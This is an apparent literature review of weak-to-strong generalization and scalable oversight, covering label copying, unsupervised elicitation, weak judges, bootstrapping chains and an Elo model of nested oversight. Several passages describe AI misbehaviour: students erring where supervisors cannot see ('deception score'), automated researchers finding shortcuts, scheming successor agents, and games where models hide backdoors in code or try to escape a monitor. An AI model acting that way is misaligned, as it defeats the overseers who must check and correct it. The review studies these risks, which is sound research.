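| 320 | about 45 to 143, and above about 650 | Still beats its teacher |
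| 480 | about 43 to 225 | Copies its teacher exactly |

In this model, the smaller student has fewer features than the input has dimensions, so it cannot reproduce the teacher and can safely use many labels. The larger student initially benefits from a wider range of label counts, but it lacks this limit and can end up copying the teacher when labels are plentiful.

The paper studied linear models with artificial data and did not test language models. Nobody knows what number would correspond to p when a company finetunes a large pretrained model on human ratings, so a million ratings might be far too few to cause copying or more than enough. Labels from an AI supervisor are cheaper than human labels, so developers who rely on them may reach the harmful range sooner.

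### Methods that discourage copying

An optimist can reply that developers do not have to use naive finetuning, and the confidence loss is the best evidence for this. Burns and colleagues found that it reduced agreement significantly, mainly because students repeated fewer of their supervisors' mistakes. In a few of its most successful cases, agreement fell below the student's accuracy, which on two-way questions means that the student repeated fewer than half of the mistakes. The method also reduced overfitting. At wide gaps on the language tasks, stopping training at the best moment instead of stopping based on agreement with the weak labels would have raised PGR by about 0.15 with naive finetuning, but only by about 0.05 with the confidence loss.

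Theory also gives some support to limiting training. Awano and Suzuki prove that, in their two-layer network, a student can learn the target feature from weak labels and finish training with its other pretrained features largely intact. They present this as a justification for early stopping, but it addresses forgetting more than copying. The result also requires training examples that the student generates mostly from the part of its knowledge relevant to the task. When the examples are more general and the student trains directly on the teacher's scores, the same network can lose features that resemble the target.

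In preliminary tests, Burns and colleagues tried many standard remedies, none of which gave a clear improvement. They put stronger penalties on large weights, randomly switched off parts of the network during training, restricted finetuning to small updates, used a loss function designed for noisy labels, and trained the student to give consistent answers when a question was rephrased. Keeping only the supervisor's most confident labels helped when about 60% of the labels were correct, but stopped helping once accuracy reached about 70 to 80%.

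In one failed attempt, adding random noise to the weak labels made students worse at reproducing the labels, particularly early in training, but did not make the students more accurate. Making imitation harder is therefore not enough, because the right answer must also become easier for the student to find.

These negative results do not rule the methods out. Burns and colleagues did not tune them fully, and they point out that their students were already poor at copying their supervisors. Restrictions on learning might help more when a student can fit the weak labels well. Poor copying also limits the evidence for the confidence loss, since its large gains came from students that could not easily imitate their supervisors.

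Other criteria might distinguish truth from imitation. Burns and colleagues suggest looking for answers that disagree with mistaken labels, come naturally to the model, and are consistent with one another. But checking for disagreement with mistaken labels requires knowing which labels are mistaken. Predicting human opinion may also come naturally to a language model, and people's beliefs can be consistent but wrong.

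A more realistic test would first train the student on a large amount of text written by its weak supervisor, including the supervisor's reasoning and mistakes. It would then repeat the usual experiment without putting the label in the prompt. Varying the amount of this text would show how quickly PGR falls as the student learns to predict its supervisor, and whether methods such as the confidence loss slow the decline.

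## Supervision where nobody can check the answer

Premise 4 also requires weak labels to keep eliciting correct answers on tasks that no person can do. All the weak-to-strong results so far come from tasks with an answer key. Burns and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that there will be no ground truth for tasks that superhuman models can solve but people cannot evaluate. Nobody can measure PGR on those tasks, so researchers have looked for substitutes.

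### What happens to PGR

Researchers need the correct answers to compute PGR, both to train the ceiling model and to score all three models. If the best answers available were the human supervisors' own, the student and the ceiling model would train on the same labels. They would then be the same model, and PGR would be 1 however many mistakes the supervisors had made.

Developers also use the answer key to choose between methods. Burns and colleagues scored their students against ground truth many times while developing their methods, although they held back GPT-4 and about half of the language datasets. Without a key, a developer comparing two methods could see that the two students disagreed on some questions, but could not tell which had improved or whether one had found a shortcut like those Anthropic's automated researchers found.

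Researchers can normally test a scaling forecast by building the larger model and measuring it. If the forecast is about how well humans can supervise a superhuman model, they could build the model and still not know whether the forecast was right.

### Proofs, records and open questions

Some tasks have an independent checker that can confirm an answer no person could have found. Mathematics is the best current example, because a computer can check every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. A mathematician can accept a machine-checked proof without following the argument, and only has to confirm that the formal statement means what it should. For a proof in ordinary prose, somebody has to read and understand the argument.

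Other tasks have answers on record that people cannot reliably work out from the information given. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, used pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and asked which the man had written. The bloggers had stated their gender, so the correct answers did not depend on anyone's judgement of the text. Five human annotators were right on 60% of the test pairs, while a language model given correctly labelled examples reached 80%. Researchers can therefore measure how much of the gap between 60% and 80% a method recovers, even though that range is above human performance.

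For much of what people would want to supervise, there is no way to check the answer and no record to compare it against. For example, tests can reveal failures in a million lines of code, but passing them does not show that the code is safe to run.

Developers need weak labels less when a task has an automatic checker, because they can train the model on the checker's verdicts. Researchers can therefore measure PGR beyond human ability mainly on the tasks that least need weak supervision. Experiments on these tasks are still useful. For example, researchers could train a student on human judgements of proofs, use a proof checker's verdicts only for scoring, and see how PGR changes as the proofs get harder. But mathematics has unusually well-defined right answers, so a good result there might not carry over to judging whether a research plan is wise.

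### Training on easy cases

People can often judge the easy cases of a task even when they can't judge the hard ones. They could provide correct labels for only the easy cases, then rely on the student model to apply what it learned to the hard ones. Burns and colleagues call this easy-to-hard generalization and tested it on chess puzzles.

The puzzles came from the website Lichess, which rates them by treating each attempt as a game between the puzzle and the player, so puzzles that strong players fail get high Elo ratings. The researchers finetuned models on correct answers to puzzles below a cutoff, which they varied from 800 to 1300, and compared them with the same models before finetuning. The finetuned models did better over the whole test set, and often on puzzles rated 1500 or higher. They did no better, or slightly worse, on puzzles rated 2000 and above.

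An average gain can hide a loss on hard puzzles. If a tenth of the puzzles are hard, a gain of 10 points on the others and a loss of 1 point on the hard ones still produce an average gain of 8.9 points. The researchers could see the difference only because the hard puzzles had known solutions. Mistakes by the supervisor cannot explain the result, since all the training answers were correct. Burns and colleagues describe the models as shifting towards good performance on easy puzzles.

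The ratings are an imperfect measure of difficulty here. They cover the whole sequence of moves in a puzzle, while the models had to find only the first. A puzzle that people find easy can also be hard for a model. The models already knew chess from pretraining, and a model with less relevant knowledge might have gained more on the hard puzzles or failed on them altogether.

The results on language tasks are more hopeful. These datasets have no difficulty ratings, so Burns and colleagues defined a question's difficulty as the compute of the smallest model that could consistently answer it. They then trained models on correct answers up to various difficulty levels, with the same number of examples each time. Accuracy generally rose as they included harder questions, but large models often did well after training only on easy ones.

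In a separate preliminary test, GPT-4 compared pairs of questions to rank them by difficulty, and students trained on the easiest 30% or 50%. Results improved with student size more steeply than in the main weak-to-strong experiments. The ranking may have been too noisy to keep hard questions out of the easy set, which would make the result look better than it is. For example, GPT-4 tended to rate longer questions as harder, though the extra context may make some of them easier.

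### Outplaying every player in the training data

A student can surpass all the people it learned from, given the right kind of data. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained language models on chess games by players below a maximum rating. Models trained on players rated up to 1000 or 1300 reached a rating of about 1500.

To do this, the models had to choose their moves at low temperature. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its moves. At a temperature of 1, it plays each move about as often as the players in its training data would. Near zero, it almost always plays the move with the highest probability, which works like a majority vote among those players.

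Suppose that in some position 40% of players find the best move and 10% choose each of six bad moves. A model that copies these proportions plays the best move 40% of the time, whereas one that always picks the most popular move plays it every time. But if the other 60% all make the same mistake, the second model always makes it too.

The players' mistakes therefore have to differ. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that its data was not diverse enough. The same condition would apply to human supervisors, since a majority vote cannot correct a mistake that most of them share. In chess, researchers can also have the model play to find out whether the vote worked.

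### Elicitation without labels

If human labels are unreliable, one could leave them out. Wen, Ankner and colleagues do this with a method called Internal Coherence Maximization, in which a pretrained model labels its own training data. The method searches for the set of labels with the highest score

U = α · Σ log P(label | question, all the other labelled examples) − number of contradictions

where P is the probability that the pretrained model gives to a label and α is a weight. The sum is high when each label is easy to predict from the others, which suggests that they all follow one concept the model understands. But the model could also predict every label if all of them were "true", so the method subtracts points for contradictions, such as two different answers to one sum both marked as correct.

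Trying every possible set of labels would take too long. The search therefore starts with about eight randomly labelled examples and repeats these steps:

1. Pick an example and give it the label that the model finds most likely, given the others.
2. Resolve any contradictions this creates.
3. Keep the change if it raises the score. If it lowers the score, keep it only occasionally, and less often as the search goes on.

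The model then trains on the resulting labels. This matched training on correct labels for checking solutions to school mathematics problems and for identifying true answers on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. It did better than training on crowdsourced human labels for judging which response was more helpful and harmless. On the blog posts it reached 80%, the same as with correct labels, so it recovered the whole gap between the annotators and the model's best performance. Only 53.8% of the annotators' training labels for the blog posts were correct, so the human labels were a very weak alternative on that task.

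Wen, Ankner and colleagues also used a version of the method to train a reward model for an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. Another reward model rated the assistant on average as good as one trained with Anthropic's production-grade human labels. The assistant scored higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and coding. This is encouraging for a method without labels, but the evidence is a reward model's scores rather than a comparison with known answers.

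The method works only for concepts that are already salient in the model. The researchers built a dataset of poems in which the preferred poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. The task description did not reveal this preference, and the method did no better than guessing. It would have the same problem with a user's unusual wishes, because consistency among the model's own answers cannot reveal them.

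The outcome is less clear when several concepts are salient to the model, such as the truth and what most people would say. The good result on TruthfulQA is some evidence that the method can elicit the truth rather than a popular error. But people have already written corrections of many misconceptions in that benchmark, so the model could have learned the corrections in pretraining.

Theory also suggests that the method works because of pretraining. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) treats coherence as a preference for labels that a pretrained model can describe briefly. This preference discourages fitting arbitrary patterns, and pretrained models are the best practical basis for it because they come closest to the process that generated the data. The paper calls the search unsupervised but the full pipeline semi-supervised. On this view, the labels still depend on what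 people have written, which gives more reason to trust them on familiar subjects than on questions that human writing does not answer.

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tested label-free methods and easy-to-hard training on less convenient data. It introduced three complications:

- a prominent feature of the text that has nothing to do with truth
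- a training set with unequal numbers of examples of each kind
- questions that the model cannot answer correctly, including normative ones.

All the prompting and probing methods in the study did worse when the text had a prominent misleading feature, and some did worse on unbalanced data. The methods were also often overconfident on normative questions. Combining several predictors helped with some misleading features but did not solve the problem. According to the paper, tests on idealized datasets may have made these methods look better than they are, and such failures could go unnoticed in real use because there would be no correct labels to reveal them.

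### Predicting which weak labels are right

Developers could try to keep only the correct weak labels instead of discarding them all. *Trust Functions* trains a small neural network to predict whether a weak supervisor's answer is correct, using the supervisor's internal activations at the end of the answer. The network learns on a dataset with known answers, then scores the supervisor's answers on a new dataset where the correct answers aren't known. The student trains on the highest-scoring answers.

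For world knowledge, the network learned on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and the researchers applied it to five other multiple-choice datasets. The weak supervisor in one set of experiments was OLMo2-1B, with an average accuracy of 43.1%. Its largest student was OLMo2-13B. The paper measures recovery from the untrained student's score instead of the supervisor's, and this makes a large difference:

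| OLMo2-13B | Accuracy | Recovery in the paper | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before finetuning | 73.8% | 0% | 0.81 |
| Finetuned on randomly chosen weak labels | 74.7% | 12% | 0.83 |
| Finetuned on the most trusted weak labels | 80.9% | 96% | 0.99 |
| Finetuned on correct labels | 81.2% | 100% | 1.00 |

Measured by performance gap recovered (PGR), even the untrained student has recovered four-fifths of the gap, and ordinary weak labels look nearly as useful as filtered ones. By the paper's measure, ordinary labels achieved little and most of the improvement came from filtering. For five of the eight students, filtered labels did as well as correct ones, within statistical error, and for one they did significantly better.

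The method also worked on harder mathematics, but its filter added little there. The network learned on MATH, a set of competition problems, and scored answers to the more difficult problems in Omni-MATH. With a supervisor that averaged only 4.27%, an 8-billion-parameter student improved from 18.9% to 26.6%. Randomly chosen weak labels brought it to 26.0%, and correct labels to 27.4%.

The network remained reliable on new examples from the same dataset and on a different dataset in the same format, but it did worse when the format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles. For superhuman tasks, researchers would have to train it on questions whose answers people can check and apply it to questions whose answers they cannot. The move from MATH to Omni-MATH is a small step in that direction, but researchers had answers for both.

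People also lack the internal activations that the method's network needs as input. The method could filter labels from an AI supervisor, but for human supervisors it would have to use visible signs such as stated confidence or hesitation. The same paper criticizes similar signs in AI supervisors because they can give high trust to confident errors and low trust to answers that are correct but uncertain.

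### Judges weaker than the model

Another option is to have a model judge the student's answers. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows how misleading this can be when the judge is weaker than the model it judges. Suppose a judge is right on 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions. Two students get all of those right and some of the others, so their true accuracies are 85% and 95%. The judge marks an answer as correct when it matches the judge's own. The weaker student matches the judge on 95% of questions, the 80% that both get right and the 15% that both get wrong. The stronger student matches it on only 85%. The judge therefore ranks the weaker student higher, and each additional question the stronger student got right would lower its score.

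Even a judge whose verdicts are right 90% of the time can overestimate or underestimate a model's accuracy by up to 10 percentage points. Two models would therefore have to differ by more than 20 points before one could be sure, from the judge's verdicts alone, which is more accurate.

The standard remedy is to collect a small number of true labels and use them to correct the judge. One averages the judge's scores over many answers, then adds the average difference between the true score and the judge's score on the answers with true labels. The result has no systematic bias, but its precision depends on how closely the two scores are correlated. If ρ is the correlation, a sample of n true labels with unlimited verdicts from the judge is worth at most

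n / (1 − ρ²)

true labels. Dorner and colleagues prove that ρ² is at most one half if the judge's verdicts are right at least half the time but no more often than the evaluated model's answers. The judge can therefore at best double the value of the true labels. This holds for any unbiased method that samples questions at random and treats the judge's verdicts simply as right or wrong.

The actual saving can be much smaller. If a judge is right 80% of the time, a model is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, then ρ² is about 0.17, and 1,000 true labels with unlimited verdicts are worth about 1,200 true labels alone. In experiments on MMLU and MT-Bench, a test of chatbots, the gain stayed below a factor of two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. When the judge gave probabilities instead of firm verdicts, the gain increased but stayed below two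 for the best models.

The maximum rises from two to four if the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model. A judge could be more accurate than the model on tasks where checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or where developers have enough data to train a specialized judge. Dorner and colleagues note that their results apply equally to human raters, so people who are less accurate than the model they assess add little to a set of true labels.

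The theorem concerns measurement, not training, so a student may still learn more than its supervisor knows, but people cannot confirm that it has with only a few true labels. The theorem also assumes that they have some true labels to begin with, and doubling the value of those labels does not help when there are none.

*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) presents a method that infers error rates without true labels by comparing several imperfect measurements of the same items. The method requires the measurements' errors to be independent of one another, given the true answer and observable features such as the item's difficulty.

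An example shows why independence matters. Suppose any two of several raters agree on 68% of yes-or-no questions. If they are equally accurate and their errors are independent, each must be right 80% of the time, because 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. But the raters might share a way of judging that is right only 60% of the time, and each randomly depart from it on 20% of questions. Any two would still agree 68% of the time, but each would be right on only 56% of questions. As the paper argues, allowing for question difficulty makes independence more plausible, but this helps with a shared misunderstanding only if the observable features show where it occurs. The paper favors methods that use true labels when people can collect them and independence is doubtful.

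### Errors the supervisor cannot see

When correct answers are available, researchers can also check which questions a student gets wrong. *Super(ficial)-alignment* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether students behave worse on questions that their supervisors do not understand. Weak models taught stronger ones to recognize the less harmful of two responses. The models ranged from GPT-2 to Mistral-7B, with further tests on Llama 3 models of up to 70 billion parameters.

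The researchers then added a conflicting goal. In one version, training rewarded the student for harmful predictions when it already leaned toward them. In another, the student also learned from helpfulness data, which can conflict with harmlessness. Some questions that a student answered correctly without the conflict, it answered incorrectly with it. The "deception score" is the share of these errors on questions where the strong model knew the answer and the supervisor didn't. The researchers counted a model as knowing the answer if it gave the correct answer a probability of at least 75% after training on correct labels.

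In the reward-modelling experiments, all the scores were around 0.2 or higher, and some were above 0.5. They rose when the student was stronger and when the supervisor was weaker. Part of the increase is automatic, because a stronger student can answer more questions that its supervisor can't. But in the example Yang and colleagues examined, the score grew faster than the share of such questions. They conclude that stronger models are probably more prone to deceive their supervisors.

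The word "deception" overstates the evidence, because the training objective can produce the same pattern without any strategy on the student's part. In the version that rewards harmful predictions, the objective pulls a student leaning towards the harmful response towards a probability of w/1.5 for the harmless one, where w is the weak label. If the supervisor is fairly unsure and w is 0.7, the target is 0.47, so the student can still favour the harmful response. If the supervisor is confident and w is 0.9, the target is 0.6, and the student moves back to favouring the harmless one. The target crosses 0.5 when w is 0.75, which is also the researchers' main threshold for knowledge.

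This calculation does not cover all the experiments. The pattern also appeared with other thresholds and when the supervisor gave only its choices, without probabilities. Even then, an uncertain supervisor makes more mistakes, so its labels do less to counteract a competing goal. Training only on the supervisor's correct, confident answers did not solve the problem. Yang and colleagues suggest that the student may infer its supervisor's weaknesses from the selection of examples. A simpler possibility is that the student had no guidance on the questions left out.

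They also tested for the effect without a conflicting goal by comparing students trained on weak labels with students trained on correct ones. The share of errors in the supervisor's blind spots again rose with the gap. They acknowledge that the supervisor's wrong labels could explain this, and that they could not fully separate that cause from deception.

Whatever the cause, where the errors occur is a problem for human oversight. In the reward-modelling experiments, a supervisor that reviewed only the questions it was sure about would have missed about a fifth or more of the errors that the conflicting goal introduced, and more than half in some pairs.

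## Crossing the gap in several small steps

People could align a model slightly more capable than themselves, use it to supervise a slightly stronger one, and repeat, rather than supervise a far stronger model directly. Burns and colleagues describe this approach, called bootstrapping, as a long-standing idea in alignment. It replaces one long extrapolation with several short ones, each closer in size to the gaps that experiments have covered. It works only if progress is gradual enough to supply the intermediate models and each one can supervise the next well enough.

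### Bootstrapping on chess

Burns and colleagues tested bootstrapping mainly on chess puzzles. A small supervisor labelled puzzles to train a larger model, that model labelled puzzles for a third, and the third labelled puzzles for the largest. When students trained directly on the small supervisor's labels, their accuracy levelled off as model size increased, but with bootstrapping it kept rising.

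In preliminary experiments, bootstrapping produced only small gains on the language datasets and none on reward modelling. The researchers think this makes sense. On chess, naive finetuning recovers much more of a narrow gap than of a wide one, so several narrow steps should do better than one wide step. On the other two tasks, PGR rose or stayed roughly constant as the gap widened, so narrow steps have no such advantage. The researchers conclude that developers will need more than this simple form of bootstrapping when a model is far more capable than its supervisor.

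Simple arithmetic suggests that a chain should help a little even when PGR is constant. Here are two invented chains, each with three students. In the first, which resembles chess, the supervisor scores 40% and the students have ceilings of 50%, 60% and 70%. PGR is 0.4 for each narrow step but 0.1 for the single wide step from the supervisor to the strongest student. In the second, which resembles reward modelling, the supervisor scores 60%, the ceilings are 64%, 68% and 72%, and PGR is always 0.1.

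| | First student | Second student | Final student | Final student, trained in one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like chess | 44.0% | 50.4% | 58.2% | 43.0% |
| Like reward modelling | 60.4% | 61.2% | 62.2% | 61.2% |

The second chain gains a point because its final student learns from a better supervisor. A preliminary experiment could easily miss a gain that small. The arithmetic also assumes that a student trained on weak labels teaches as well as an equally accurate model trained on correct answers, and newer experiments cast doubt on that.

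### Longer chains

Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation*, trained chains of up to five models, from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, on mathematics problems. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own solutions, and training rewards it for each token to which the teacher gives a higher probability than the student does. The researchers trained only the smallest model by reinforcement learning on correct answers. Every later teacher was the best model from the previous stage.

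| Student | End of a chain | One step from the 0.5B teacher |
|---|---|---|
| 3B | 60.4% | 61.4% |
| 7B | 70.0–71.3% | 72.7% |
| 14B | 76.8% | 77.7% |

Longer chains scored slightly lower than shorter ones. A second version of the method showed the same pattern, with the full chain scoring 79.4% and one step scoring 79.9% at 14 billion parameters. These differences are small, so they are better evidence that chains did not help than that they did harm.

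The intermediate teachers were more accurate than the original one, but they did not teach better. The 1.5B model scored 53.0% after training, against 39.8% for the 0.5B teacher, yet its 3B student did slightly worse. Bao and colleagues summarize such results with a fitted formula:

student's error = 0.97 × S^(−0.30) × T^0.27 × (teacher's error)^0.95

where S and T are the sizes of student and teacher in billions of parameters, with T capped at S. The exponent on T is positive, so if two teachers have the same score, the smaller one produces the better student. Replacing the 0.5B teacher with the 1.5B one reduces the student's predicted error by 21% because of the better score, but raises it by 35% because of the larger size. The net result is an error about 6% higher.

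The formula was partly fitted to the chains, but it also passed a separate test. A 3B teacher that had completed only a tenth of its training scored 66.0%, slightly more than a fully trained 1.5B teacher at 63.6%. The formula predicted that a 7B student of the 3B teacher would reach only 74.1%, and the student reached 73.8%. The student of the 1.5B teacher reached 77.5%, even though its teacher was smaller and less accurate.

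The result from Bao and colleagues fits the explanation that Burns and colleagues gave for the gains from bootstrapping on chess, although Bao and colleagues say that it reverses those gains. If the ceiling is the same student trained directly by reinforcement learning, the reported scores imply a one-step PGR of about 0.64 for the 3B student and 0.80 for the 14B student. PGR therefore rose with student size, as it did on the language datasets, where bootstrapping also added little.

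Chains might help more with a training method that works badly across wide gaps. When students first trained on solutions written by the 0.5B teacher, their best later scores were 6.6 points lower for the 3B student and 19.4 points lower for the 14B student. Smaller steps might have avoided some of that loss, but the chains did not include this kind of training.

*Trust Functions* reports a more successful chain on chess puzzles, from a teacher with 0.6 billion parameters to a student with 14 billion. Each student trained on the labels that the paper's filter rated most trustworthy.

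| Training of the 14B student | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered labels from the 0.6B teacher | 38.1% |
| Unfiltered labels, full chain | 39.1% |
| Filtered labels from the 0.6B teacher | 44.1% |
| Filtered labels from an 8B teacher | 46.1% |
| Filtered labels, full chain | 48.2% |
| Correct answers to the same number of puzzles | 40.0% |

Without filtering, the chain gained only one point. There was little left to gain, because the 0.6B teacher's accuracy was 6.9% and one step had already reached a PGR of 0.94. With filtering, the chain's lead over one step grew from 1.5 points for the 4B student to 4.1 points for the 14B student. The filtered students could surpass the student trained on correct answers largely because the filter selected more useful puzzles. In the one-step experiment, replacing the few wrong labels among those puzzles with the official answers lowered the score only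 from 44.1% to 43.6%.

Both studies used correct answers along the way. The filter is trained on labelled puzzles and takes a particular teacher's activations as input, so a new teacher needs a new filter. The mathematics chains used held-out answers to choose the best model at each stage. Without those answers, a developer could easily train for too long, because the reward based on the teacher's probabilities kept rising in every case where a student's accuracy fell late in training.

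### An Elo model of oversight

The experiments so far measure how well a chain transfers skill, but a supervisor may also have to stop a stronger model that is working against it. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) studies this problem and calls it nested scalable oversight. A trusted model oversees a stronger one, and if that succeeds, the stronger model becomes the trusted overseer of the next.

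They treat each step as a game between an overseer and the model it oversees. Each side has an Elo rating for its role in that game, which depends on its general capability g:

- Up to some level g₁ the model is too weak to play properly, and its rating stays at a minimum.
- Between g₁ and a higher level g₂ the rating rises in a straight line.
- Above g₂ the rating stays at a maximum, because extra capability no longer helps. Two perfect players of tic-tac-toe always draw, however intelligent they are.

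The researchers first looked for this shape in a counting game. Players take turns adding between one and four to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. Language models wrote programs to play it, and the programs' ratings showed both plateaus and the rise between them, with some irregularities among the weaker models.

The overseer's chance of winning follows the same Elo formula as a player's chance of solving a chess puzzle. If the overseer's rating is E_G and its opponent's is E_H, it is

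p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

An entire chain succeeds only if every overseer wins, so for n steps

success = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Suppose both ratings rise by one point for each point of general capability, and the steps are equally large. Let G be the general gap between the first overseer and the final model, and D the final model's lead over the first overseer in the game itself. The product then becomes

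success = [1 + 10^((D − G + G/n)/400)]^(−n)

The difference G − D is the overseer's advantage over an opponent of equal general capability. It measures how far the task favours oversight. With a general gap of 400 points, two cases give very different results:

| Final model's lead in the game (D) | Steps | Overseer's lead at each step | Success at each step | Success of the chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
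| 0 | 1 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0 | 2 | 200 | 76% | 58% |
| 0 | 4 | 300 | 85% | 52% |
| 400 | 1 | −400 | 9% | 9% |
| 400 | 2 | −200 | 24% | 6% |
| 400 | 4 | −100 | 36% | 2% |

When D is 0, the task favours the overseer by 400 points, and a second step raises the chance of success. With four steps, the extra chances to fail cancel most of that benefit. When D is 400, the task favours neither side, and each additional step makes success less likely.

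Using more steps reduces G/n but leaves G − D unchanged. Even a tiny step therefore carries some risk, and with enough steps the chance of success falls towards zero. At a gap of 400, a second step helps only if the task favours the overseer by more than about 174 points. Engels and colleagues prove that one step is always best when D equals G. They also show that the best number of steps approaches G × ln(10)/400 for tasks that favour the overseer very strongly. This limit is 2.3 for a gap of 400 and 8.6 for a gap of 1,500.

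If failure would be serious, the steps in a chain also need to be far more reliable than those in the table. For a ten-step chain to succeed 99% of the time, each overseer has to win 99.9% of the time, which requires a lead of about 1,200 points in the game.

### Results from four games

Engels and colleagues then estimated ratings for up to 14 language models in four games. In Mafia, villagers try to identify a hidden opponent. In Debate, a judge decides which of two debaters is defending the right answer. In Backdoor Code, a reviewer checks a program for a deliberately hidden fault. In Wargames, a monitor tries to contain an AI system in a simulated scenario.

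| Game | Ratings as general capability rises | Estimated success at a gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Overseer's rises, opponent's stays flat | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Both rise, overseer's faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Both rise, opponent's faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Overseer's rises, opponent's stays mostly flat | 9.4% |

Each estimate already uses the best number of steps for that game, and success generally becomes less likely if the final model is even stronger. The Debate result is weaker than it looks, because a judge who picked a side at random would succeed half the time. It also comes from one question set, TruthfulQA. Two other sets gave similar trends, but on a fourth, BoolQ, neither side's rating changed much with capability.

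The slopes still suggest which forms of oversight are worth developing. An overseer benefits from a task that favours it at equal capability, and from one where extra capability helps it more than its opponent. Where the overseer's rating rose faster than its opponent's, the best number of steps increased with the gap. In Backdoor Code, two steps were best for mid-sized gaps and one step was best for larger ones. The opponent's slope was steeper in that game because stronger models produced valid entries more often, though those entries were no harder to detect.

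The estimates at a gap of 400 are extrapolations. General capability here means a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the answers of two models. Ratings in the study ranged from 1103 to 1377, so no two models were more than 274 points apart. The estimates extend the fitted lines beyond that range and assume that neither side reaches a plateau.

The games are also much simpler than real oversight. The researchers prompted models to act as opponents rather than training them to. Many of the hidden faults in the programs would have been obvious to people, and acting out an escape in a story is very different from escaping. The debates assume that the two debaters really oppose each other. None of the games involved training one model on another's labels, although Engels and colleagues suggest that their framework could cover this too. A success rate of about 10% is therefore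 not an estimate of how well weak-to-strong training would work.

### Whether steps fail independently

Multiplying the success rates assumes the steps are independent, but Engels and colleagues tested each game only as a single step. They note that in practice one step may affect another, which could worsen or lessen errors.

If steps tend to succeed or fail together, the whole chain succeeds more often than the product of their success rates. On a task that favours neither side, each step of a two-step chain succeeds 24% of the time. The chain then succeeds 6% of the time if the steps are independent, but 24% of the time if they always succeed together. Crossing the whole gap in one step succeeds 9% of the time, so the finding that one step is best on this task depends on independence. On the task that favours the overseer by 400 points, each of the two steps succeeds 76% of the time, so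 the chain succeeds between 52% and 76% of the time, and two steps are better than one however the steps depend on each other.

Shared failures do more damage when developers count on later models to catch earlier mistakes. If two reviewers each miss 10% of flaws, only 1% get past both when their misses are independent, but 10% do when they miss the same flaws. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Such matches were substantially more common among accurate models, models from the same developer and models with the same base architecture. The most capable models in a chain built within one company's model family could meet all three conditions.

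A preliminary analysis in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* suggests that switching to a different architecture, such as Mamba, may do little to make models' errors more diverse. The paper also found that similarity rose only slightly on harder questions, so difficulty does not explain why more capable models share more mistakes.

Training labels can carry mistakes along a chain too. Suppose 20% of human labels are wrong, half through careless slips and half through a blind spot that all the raters share. The first student may filter out the slips but learn the blind spot. Its labels for the second student would then be wrong 10% of the time, always in the same way. The second student would have no random noise left to remove, and the remaining mistake would be easy to learn. The chain would improve at its first step and then stop, and its developers could not detect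 this from agreement between successive models.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) examines a similar danger when the models in the chain are researchers. In the plan it considers, people and copies of one AI agent study whether the next agent is scheming, meaning that it pursues a hidden goal. They combine the evidence into an estimate of the risk. If the estimate is low enough, developers deploy the new agent, which then helps to assess its own successor.

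Even if none of the agents is scheming at first, their research may contain mistakes that people fail to notice. Training on human approval makes this more likely, because the remaining mistakes will tend to be the ones that reviewers miss. The agents also share weights, training data and methods, so their studies are not independent, and a large body of evidence can be weaker than it appears. Suppose ten studies would each fail to detect scheming 30% of the time. If they were independent, all ten would fail about six times in a million. But if there is a 10% chance that they share a false assumption that would make every study fail, the chance that all ten fail is at least 10%.

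Assessors must also examine more than the next agent's motives if that agent will do alignment research. Bowkis and colleagues point out that they must then estimate whether anyone will be able to judge its research well enough to assess the agent after it. Smaller steps in capability may make each assessment easier, but they require more assessments. In most fields, later experiments would eventually expose a mistaken assessment, but here developers may deploy a misaligned agent before anyone finds the mistake.

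## Whether the extrapolation is warranted at all

A curve that fits every measured point may still change direction beyond them. Researchers have forecast the performance of large AI models from small ones for years, and their track record gives some idea of which curves are likely to hold at larger scales.

### Forecasts that held

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two successful forecasts from models that used 1,000 to 10,000 times less compute than GPT-4. One was of GPT-4's final loss, its average error in predicting the next token, on a set of internal code that was not in the training data. Shortly after the training run started, the company fitted this curve to the smaller models:

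L(C) = a · C^b + c

Here C is training compute, b is negative, and c is the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute. The forecast used no partial results from the run, and it was highly accurate.

The other forecast was for HumanEval, a set of problems solved by writing short Python functions. The company extrapolated over a factor of about 1,000 and registered its predictions before training ended. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were accurate for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest one.

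These forecasts spanned three to four orders of magnitude, about the same as the gap Burns and colleagues assume in their plan. But the conditions were favourable. OpenAI had trained all the models in the same way, on infrastructure built to behave predictably at different scales. It forecast averages, because performance on a single coding problem can get worse as models grow. It also restricted the coding curve to problems that every model in the series could solve at least once, so the method cannot forecast abilities that small models lack entirely.

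### Trends that turned

The Inverse Scaling Prize, a 2022 contest, rewarded people who found tasks on which larger language models do worse. Eleven tasks won prizes. Performance on them fell with size in several model families, with models of up to 280 billion parameters. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) then tested Google's PaLM models, the largest of which used about 4.5 times as much compute as any model in the contest. Performance kept falling on only four tasks. On six it fell and then rose again, and on one it rose throughout. Extending the earlier curves by less than one order of magnitude would therefore have given the wrong direction on seven of the eleven tasks.

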